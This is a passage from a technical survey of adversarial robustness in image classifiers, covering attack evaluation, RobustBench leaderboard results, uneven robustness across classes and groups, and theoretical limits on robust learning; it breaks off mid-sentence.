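The choice of loss in an attack can matter more than the quality of the search. Croce and Hein tested 43 models with fixed-step PGD and with their own version, which halves the step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. With cross-entropy loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under fixed-step PGD and 54.00% under the improved version. Fixed-step PGD with a loss based on score differences reduced it to 50.42%, and the improved version with Croce and Hein's own loss reduced it to 48.53%.

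Adaptive tests often failed because designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Combining a defence with adversarial training sometimes left a model less robust than adversarial training alone, because the defence weakened the attack used in training and the model learned to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, and Croce and Hein present it as one.

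### Planting an error to test the attack

When an attack fails, a tester needs to know whether the model is robust or the attack is broken. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for this that runs on each test image, and the re-test of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" used it.

1. Freeze the whole network except its last layer.
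2. Pick random points well inside the image's perturbation set, and at least one point near its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the edge point a different class from the others. The modified model now certainly has an error within the allowed radius.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model and count how often it finds an error.

An attack that often misses errors deliberately planted in a model can't support a claim that the original model has none. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences used attacks that failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. An attack that passes may still miss real errors, since planted ones may be easier to find.

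Croce and colleagues limited which models their benchmark, RobustBench, accepts. It generally excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on all three. They also run the standard evaluation themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. A listed model's resistance to attack is more meaningful as a result, because others can attack it properly.

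### The defence that kept most of its score

Adversarial training has done much better than the defences above. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost only about three points to AutoAttack in 2020. In April 2026 RobustBench still listed the resulting 44.04% as the best known estimate of the model's robust accuracy, so nobody had reported a stronger attack on it. Rice, Wong and Kolter's early-stopped model fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%. CURE, the curvature penalty, has 38.50% on the leaderboard, close to what its designers measured.

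Adversarial training has probably held up against stronger attacks because it produces an ordinary network, with no extra component to block the gradient. Training against a strong enough attack also removes many of the errors that a later attack of the same kind would find. The method can still fail when the training attack is weak, as in catastrophic overfitting.

Later models of this kind scored much higher. For each year with a new record, the table gives the best score, in per cent, from the leaderboards that Croce and colleagues maintain. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

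| Year | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | – | – |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | – | – |

These were still the top scores in copies of the leaderboards from April and May 2026. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so newer results may exist elsewhere. Much of the progress came from extra data, first real unlabelled images and later synthetic ones. The 2024 record holder used 300 million synthetic images. AutoAttack remains the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 preprint.

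The column for the best known attack shows where AutoAttack's scores have been too high. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, only five have lost more than 0.2 points to any other attack. All five use something beyond the standard parts of a network, such as an unusual activation function or a rule for mixing two classifiers. Three of them add a component to an adversarially trained network that has its own entry:

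| Original network | Original, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

Each addition appeared to gain between one and five points under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks each model scored below the network it was built on. The plain networks' scores have hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, for example, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench.

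The column includes only attacks that somebody has run and reported, and some models attract far more attention than others. Croce and colleagues note that researchers usually test new attacks on the models of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES, so some attacks may be overfitted to those models. Such attacks could miss weaknesses in newer models.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models that he took from RobustBench with ordinary models. The gap depends heavily on the comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 12.0 points less than the best ordinary model of any design, but only 7.6 points less than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The fairest figures use only models for which he found the clean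 accuracy of exactly the same architecture:

| Benchmark | Robust models | With an exact match | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 41 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 9 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 10 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 30 | −8.5 |

Even these figures mix training methods, since the ordinary models come from other teams and many robust models had extra training images, which could hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more direct comparison, because the same researchers trained three ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training. With ordinary training, the networks reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on clean images. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, about eight or nine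 points lower.

Robust networks now lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than they used to. The 2024 record holder classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, one point less than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference, though that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. An ensemble that mixes a robust and an ordinary classifier reaches 95.23% on clean images and 68.06% under attack. Compared with the record holder, it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy and loses about six points of robustness. Whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable is a theoretical question.

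### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula. For perfect synthetic images it reduces to

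$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink to zero and the loss approaches $E$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

The same team's record model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$, roughly a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time some 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained, and better algorithms could lower it, but it suggests that scaling current methods won't close the gap with human performance.

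A small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that model errors don't account for all of the gap to 100% robust accuracy. They showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted the original label. An attack on a robust network often has to change what the image seems to show, and a horse may stop looking like a horse. A radius of 8/255 is too large to preserve the right answer on such images, so a model could score 100% at this radius only by giving answers that people would reject.

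Scale also improves robustness only slowly against changes outside this perturbation set. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on visible changes such as geometric masks, corruptions and unusual artistic styles. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the effect of data alone may be smaller.

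### How much a failed attack is worth

Each serious attack that fails should raise confidence in a model, and the increase should be larger if the attack was more likely to find a weakness that existed. Suppose a tester thinks a new defence has a 50% chance of a large hidden weakness, and that each competent attempt would independently find such a weakness 60% of the time. After one failed attempt, the probability of a hidden weakness falls to 29%. After three it is 6%, and after six it is 0.4%.

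This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all six use the same loss and the same misleading gradients, they may fail for the same reason, and the probability stays close to 29%. ADP's original evaluation had this problem. Adversarial training deserves more confidence because different teams have attacked it with different methods, including some that use no gradients. The result also depends on the starting probability, and after the re-tests of 2017 to 2020, 50% looks high for a new defence with an unusual component.

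The 2024 record holder still classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every attack tried. This supports confidence in its overall score, but doesn't guarantee its answer on any particular image. A new attack is unlikely to make it misclassify another thousand, but could plausibly make it misclassify another ten, and nobody can say in advance which ten.

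## When robustness improves on average, which cases stay weak?

A robust network's remaining errors are concentrated in certain classes, certain kinds of image change and certain small groups within the data. When a training method raises average robustness, most of the gain may go to cases that were already easy.

### Strong and weak classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and with adversarial training, then attacked both with 20-step PGD at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences between classes. Their error rates give these accuracies in per cent:

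| Class | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
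| **Average** | 94.2 | 83.8 | 44.7 |
| **Worst class** | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |

The ordinary network had 0% accuracy under attack in every class. Adversarial training raised accuracy in all of them, but by 66 percentage points for cars and only 17 for cats. The resulting accuracies fall into two clusters, with six classes above 48% and four below 34%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes the same pattern and leaves its cause to future work.

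An average over ten classes changes little when only one of them changes. If the five strongest classes each gained four points and the network misclassified every attacked cat image, the average would still rise by 0.3 points.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that different networks are weak on much the same classes. For each network, they measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared these patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. With ordinary training, the similarity between architectures was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, and changing the optimiser or the weight decay made almost no difference. They therefore attribute the weakness mainly to the data, since classes such as cats and dogs share many features and networks easily confuse them.

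Xu and colleagues describe the gap between classes as negligible after ordinary training, while Benz and colleagues find a gap there too and say that adversarial training widens it. Xu and colleagues' own figures fit Benz and colleagues' description better. The best and worst classes differ in clean accuracy by 9.5 points after ordinary training and by 28.7 points after adversarial training. But the error rate for cats is about six times the rate for cars in both cases, so much of the widening may come from errors becoming more common in all classes.

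Networks that are more robust on average don't seem to be more even across classes. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training with a larger perturbation radius widens the gap in robust accuracy between classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored the robustness of 22 networks from RobustBench without attacking them. Cat was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and networks with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes. Part of this trend is unavoidable, because a network that scores close to zero on every class can't have a large gap.

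The scores that Shah and colleagues call certified don't guarantee the robustness of the networks themselves. Each score depends on the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes, which are calculated after dividing the network's outputs by a constant that the tester chooses. Changing the constant changes the score without moving any boundary between classes, so the score can't be a proven distance to the nearest error. The scores are still useful for comparing classes.

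Certification doesn't remove the gap between classes either. Xu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to give a probabilistic certificate of robustness. They again found high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships.

### How a better average can hurt the harder class

To examine whether the gap is only a by-product of lower average accuracy, Xu and colleagues used a simple model in which the best robust classifier accepts more errors on one class to reduce errors on the other. A version with a single input value shows how this works.

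Inputs of the easy class cluster around −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and inputs of the hard class scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks a boundary and assigns everything above it to the hard class. Without an attacker, the boundary with the lowest average error is −0.78. If an attacker may move any input by up to 1, the best boundary for the average is −0.34. The error rates, in per cent, are:

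| Boundary | Easy, clean | Hard, clean | Easy, attacked | Hard, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| −0.34 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |

A move of 1 is a full standard deviation for the easy class but only half of one for the hard class, so the attack does more damage to the easy class. Minimising the average robust error therefore shifts the boundary away from the easy class, which raises the hard class's robust error by almost half. The calculation already uses the exact worst case for every input, so the objective itself favours the easy class, and a stronger attack during training would not help.

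In real networks, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in every class. Xu and colleagues reproduce this by adding features to their model that are weak enough for an attacker to reverse. When the classifier has to stop using those features, both classes lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

### Training for the worst class

One remedy is to change the objective. For each class $y$, let $D_y$ be the distribution of its images. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, minimise the robust loss of whichever class currently has the highest:

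$$\min_\theta\ \max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Class focused online learning (CFOL) draws each training image in two steps. It first picks a class, giving a higher chance to classes that have had high losses, then picks a random image from that class. It always spreads half of the probability evenly across the classes, so no class drops out of training. The extra computation is negligible.

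Xu and colleagues' method, fair robust learning (FRL), starts from an adversarially trained network and measures each class's error on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as five points, FRL gives that class more weight, enlarges its training radius up to 16/255, or both. Adding weight alone worked poorly. When the researchers raised the weight on boundary errors for deer, fewer deer images lay close to the boundary, but the network misclassified more unaltered ones.

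These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with FRL using both changes:

| Training | Average, clean | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Xu, small network) | 84.5 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| FRL (small network) | 83.0 | 47.3 | 30.5 |
| Adversarial training (Xu, large network) | 86.0 | 47.8 | 21.2 |
| FRL (large network) | 84.6 | 46.8 | 32.9 |
| Adversarial training (Pethick) | 82.4 | 51.4 | 23.5 |
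| CFOL | 83.1 | 50.1 | 32.0 |

The worst class gained between 8 and 13 points, and average robust accuracy fell by at most about one point. (Xu and colleagues' summary gives an average of 43.6% for the small network, slightly below the 44.7% that follows from their class-by-class figures.) That is a good trade-off, and it suggests that ordinary adversarial training leaves weak classes weaker than necessary. But even after the repair, the network fails on two thirds of the attacked images in its worst class. The problem is worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 28% average robust accuracy and 0% on its worst class.

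A theorem about CFOL bounds the worst class's loss on the training images, averaged over several versions of the network saved during training. The bound's largest term is six times the network's average loss during training, where losses range from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore uninformative once that average exceeds one sixth, as it almost certainly does for a network that ends up failing on half of the attacked test images.

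A method that raises the weight of weak classes also has to identify which classes are weak on new images. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the worst class on the training images may not be the worst on the test images. FRL and a later reweighting method widened this mismatch. Most of the other methods surveyed in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also adjust weights or attack settings class by class, so they may share the problem.

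Jin and colleagues instead penalise the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. Its column for cats sums to the error rate for cats, so the largest column sum is the worst class's error. They prove that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the worst class's robust error on new data is at most a constant times the matrix's spectral norm (the most it can stretch any vector), plus a term that grows with the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weights. If ten layers each had a norm of 2, that product would be about 1,000, and the bound would be far above 100% for any realistic training set. The theorem gives a reason to use the penalty, which improved worst-class accuracy in their experiments, but it doesn't guarantee useful accuracy.

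### Protection against one kind of change

A network can also be strong against one perturbation set and weak against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on MNIST against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, and then against all three, using the most damaging attack on each image. They tested each network with every attack, including some that don't use gradients. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstood all three kinds of attack.

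| Trained against | ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | ℓ1, radius 10 | ℓ2, radius 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training against all the attacks helped, but accuracy stayed far below the 71.8% that would be possible if one network could match each network trained against a single attack, and if those networks failed on the same images. The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, where a network trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks withstood both on 61.1% of images, about five points below the equivalent ideal for that dataset. A network trained only on ℓ∞ noise at 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that noise, but 8.9% when the attacker could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

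Gradient masking explains part of the MNIST result. Most MNIST pixels are exactly zero, and the ℓ∞-trained network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel past that threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no direction to follow. The networks trained against all three attacks also learned to ignore low pixel values, which made their training loss look good.

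Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. In their model, an input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with high probability, and many weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 reverses the weak features on average and barely touches the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but moves the sum of the weak ones by only 2 out of about 200. Relying on either kind of feature leaves the classifier open to one of the attackers, and by the theorem, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, even if it combines both kinds. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions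 are much simpler than real images. Their experiments on images show a trade-off, but don't show that robustness to both attacks is impossible.

Robustness to each of two types of perturbation doesn't imply robustness to a mixture of them. For example, an attacker might use half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. Such mixtures cut the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only three points, which is consistent with their proof that, for a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

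*MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) later widened the range of attacks, testing 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri, average robustness had improved, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. With so many settings, the worst case probably depends mostly on the strongest ones. Talluri himself reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness over several kinds of attack on current CIFAR-10 models, though nobody seems to have checked that figure independently. He also describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that keeps retraining a model as new attacks appear while preserving its resistance to old ones. The method offers no guarantee against attacks that the training didn't cover.

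### Noise, fog and unfamiliar colours

Trade-offs also occur without an attacker. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adding random noise to training images and adversarial training both made networks more robust to corruptions that vary quickly from pixel to pixel, such as noise, but less robust to smooth ones, such as fog or a loss of contrast.

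A network that averages two neighbouring pixels removes noise that raises one by 10 and lowers the other by 10, but it does not remove fog that lightens both by 10. Training on noise therefore teaches the network to rely on smooth patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Yin and colleagues found that a more varied set of alterations during training reduced the trade-off and gave the best average result on a standard set of corruptions. Tramèr and Boneh note that two other studies similarly found no single classifier that was best under every corruption.

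Zimmerli and colleagues found a comparable limit in 2025 with coloured geometric masks laid over photographs. They retrained three networks with masks on half of the training images, then tested them on unfamiliar masks. The protection carried over to new shapes but not to new colours. The masked images remained recognisable to people, as six who classified them were right more than 93% of the time at every level of opacity. Larger networks did better on average over all the alterations in the study, with an attack success rate 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in size. This relation was much stronger than the one with training data.

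### Small groups and new domains

The labels identify each class, but weak cases may also form groups that cut across classes. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women. A network that learns to recognise blond hair can therefore score well on average while failing on blond men.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the worst-class idea to such groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, the objective is

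$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The adversary in group DRO only chooses the group and, unlike in adversarial training, does not alter the inputs. Training gives each group a weight, multiplies it after each step by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and has a loss of 0.1, while the other 5% has a loss of 2. The average loss, which ordinary training minimises, is only 0.195, but the group DRO loss is 2. If the two weights start out equal and the step size is 1, the small group's weight rises to 0.87 after one update. Pethick and colleagues show that a reweighted form of CFOL uses the same update, with classes as groups.

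Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective alone often did little for large networks. On CelebA, ordinary training reached about 95% average accuracy and about 41% on the worst group, and group DRO with the usual settings did no better. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group. The highest group loss is then no more informative than the average, and the network still misclassifies many new images from the small group.

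Much stronger weight decay, or stopping training early, kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. With strong weight decay, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy on CelebA to about 87%, while average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Ordinary training with the same weight decay didn't help the worst group, so the improvement required both group DRO and strong weight decay. Group DRO also needs group labels for the training data.

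*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work in which fairness methods gave underrepresented groups more influence on training but brought the decision boundary closer to the training examples, which made those groups easier to attack.

When the test data come from a domain that was absent in training, training cannot give that domain more weight. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares methods for this problem on seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A network is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. Under the same conditions, with equal effort spent on tuning, no method, including Group DRO, beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about one point on average. Many earlier gains had apparently come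 from differences in networks and tuning.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Two networks can have the same average accuracy but be weak on different cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary test images but more than 2 points on heavily pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good networks training will produce. A developer can't tell from the ordinary test which copy will cope with pixelation. The effect was more extreme in Li and colleagues' runs of TRADES, where changing only the seed halved accuracy under AutoAttack.

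Averaging the predictions of several such networks gives a deep ensemble, which should smooth out these accidents. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared the calibration of deep ensembles with that of other methods for estimating uncertainty. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Ensembles did best overall as the images became more corrupted, and about five members were enough for most of the gain, but every method's calibration still got worse.

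Good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration for any particular group. Suppose a network is 95% confident in its prediction for each of 1,000 images. If it is right on 98% of 900 easy images and 68% of 100 hard ones, it is right on 95% overall. Its calibration is perfect on average, but it makes more than six times as many errors on the hard images as its confidence implies.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network with the same accuracy on ordinary data largely matches the gains of ensembles under shift. Disagreement between ensemble members added little further protection in their tests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for attacks in their counts on MNIST, where varied architectures helped more than varied starting weights.

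## Does theory rule out uniform robustness from training alone?

Training uses finitely many inputs, while a guarantee covers every input in a set, nearly all of them untested. If a network classifies every allowed version of every training image correctly, adding a term to its scores that is zero on all those versions and large everywhere else leaves even the exact robust loss on the training set unchanged. The new network can still be wrong on almost every new image. Ruling out such a network requires an assumption about where new inputs come from, how fast the function can change, or which functions training can produce.

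### Bounds that carry over to new inputs

A robust generalisation bound assumes that new inputs come independently from the same source as the training data, and that training picks its model from a limited family. For one fixed model, an input is either breakable or not, so the robust error on $n$ independent inputs is an ordinary average and rarely strays far from its true value. If training chooses among $N$ models, then with a probability of at least $1-\eta$

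$$\text{true robust error}\ \le\ \text{robust error on the training set}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

If the right-hand side were small, training alone would guarantee a limit on the share of breakable inputs. But a network with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a family of $2^{32p}$ models, so $\ln N$ is about $22p$. With a million parameters and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the square root is about 15. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion images.

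Finer bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of the number of models. According to Peter's *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved an adversarial bound in 2024 that matches the best-known bound of this type for ordinary error, without the extra factors in earlier adversarial bounds. The ordinary bound is very loose for large networks. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST images with single-step attacks, and the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow steeply with depth or width, although traditional bounds do. Informative bounds exist for special cases. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues published some for stochastic neural networks in 2024, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives others for linear models, though it says they may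 appear conservative.

A held-out test set avoids most of this problem. If the model is fixed before anyone looks at 10,000 fresh images, $N$ is 1 and the square-root term is only 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But attacks can only bound the first term from below, so a guarantee still needs verification.

### Robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The researchers looked for an explanation in a simple model with two classes, whose means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown $d$-dimensional vector of length $\sqrt d$. Each input is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation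 of order $d^{1/4}$ in each coordinate.

One example is then enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%. For an ℓ∞ radius $\varepsilon$ of constant size, however, the number of examples needed for robust learning satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Below the lower limit, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This includes algorithms that deliver proofs with their classifiers.

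A numerical case shows why robustness needs the extra examples. Let $d$ be 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, let the values of $\theta$ be about 1 in size, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 3.7. The learner uses one example of the first class as its weight vector $w$. On a new input the margin is about 3,070 on average and varies by about 810, so the answer is almost always right. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can lower the margin by $0.5\lVert w\rVert_1$, or about 4,700, because the noise in $w$ makes $\lVert w\rVert_1$ large. Averaging ten examples removes most of that noise. The attacker can then lower the margin by only about 1,900, and the answer stays correct.

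So ten examples suffice here, although $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55. The square root describes how the requirement grows with dimension, up to constants and a logarithm, and doesn't give the number of images CIFAR-10 needs. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) also stresses that the separation reaches only $\sqrt d$, which more data can overcome. The large gains on RobustBench from extra training images are consistent with this.

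Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second model, where every value is +1 or −1. A network that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning as well as ordinary learning. Linear classifiers can't round, and still need many examples. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Real photographs might also contain less noise than the Gaussian model assumes, and a network's design might already suit them.

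### Errors close to most inputs

In high dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie near almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, where the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Suppose a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $d$ dimensions. However its errors are arranged, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

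$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$.

On a unit sphere, errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10. Moving the cap's edge to twice that height requires cutting the error rate to about two in a million.

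The experiment agreed with the theory. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but PGD restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and this task has perfect solutions. One small network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, found one when trained on unlimited data. When training started from a perfect solution, however, the network's average loss fell while its worst loss rose rapidly, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Minimising the average loss therefore led the network away from a perfectly robust solution that it could represent. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a robust classifier on the spheres.

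Real images leave more room for robustness than the spheres do. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why the network's errors are so close to the images.

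Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, and let $U$ be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform spread over all images. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

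$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If $U$ is 1, the bound at a radius of 1 is 99.97% for every classifier, however it was trained or certified. But real classes are far from uniform. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10 images used only half the range of each of the 3,072 colour values. Then $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the bound would be uninformative until the radius reached about 18. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For such a class, the same formula is also uninformative about ℓ∞ attacks, whose radius can't usefully exceed 1. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension.

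### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a theorem that holds even with unlimited data. The inputs are of the same kind as in Tramèr and Boneh's later model, where an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the many weak features but not the strong one. Here the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

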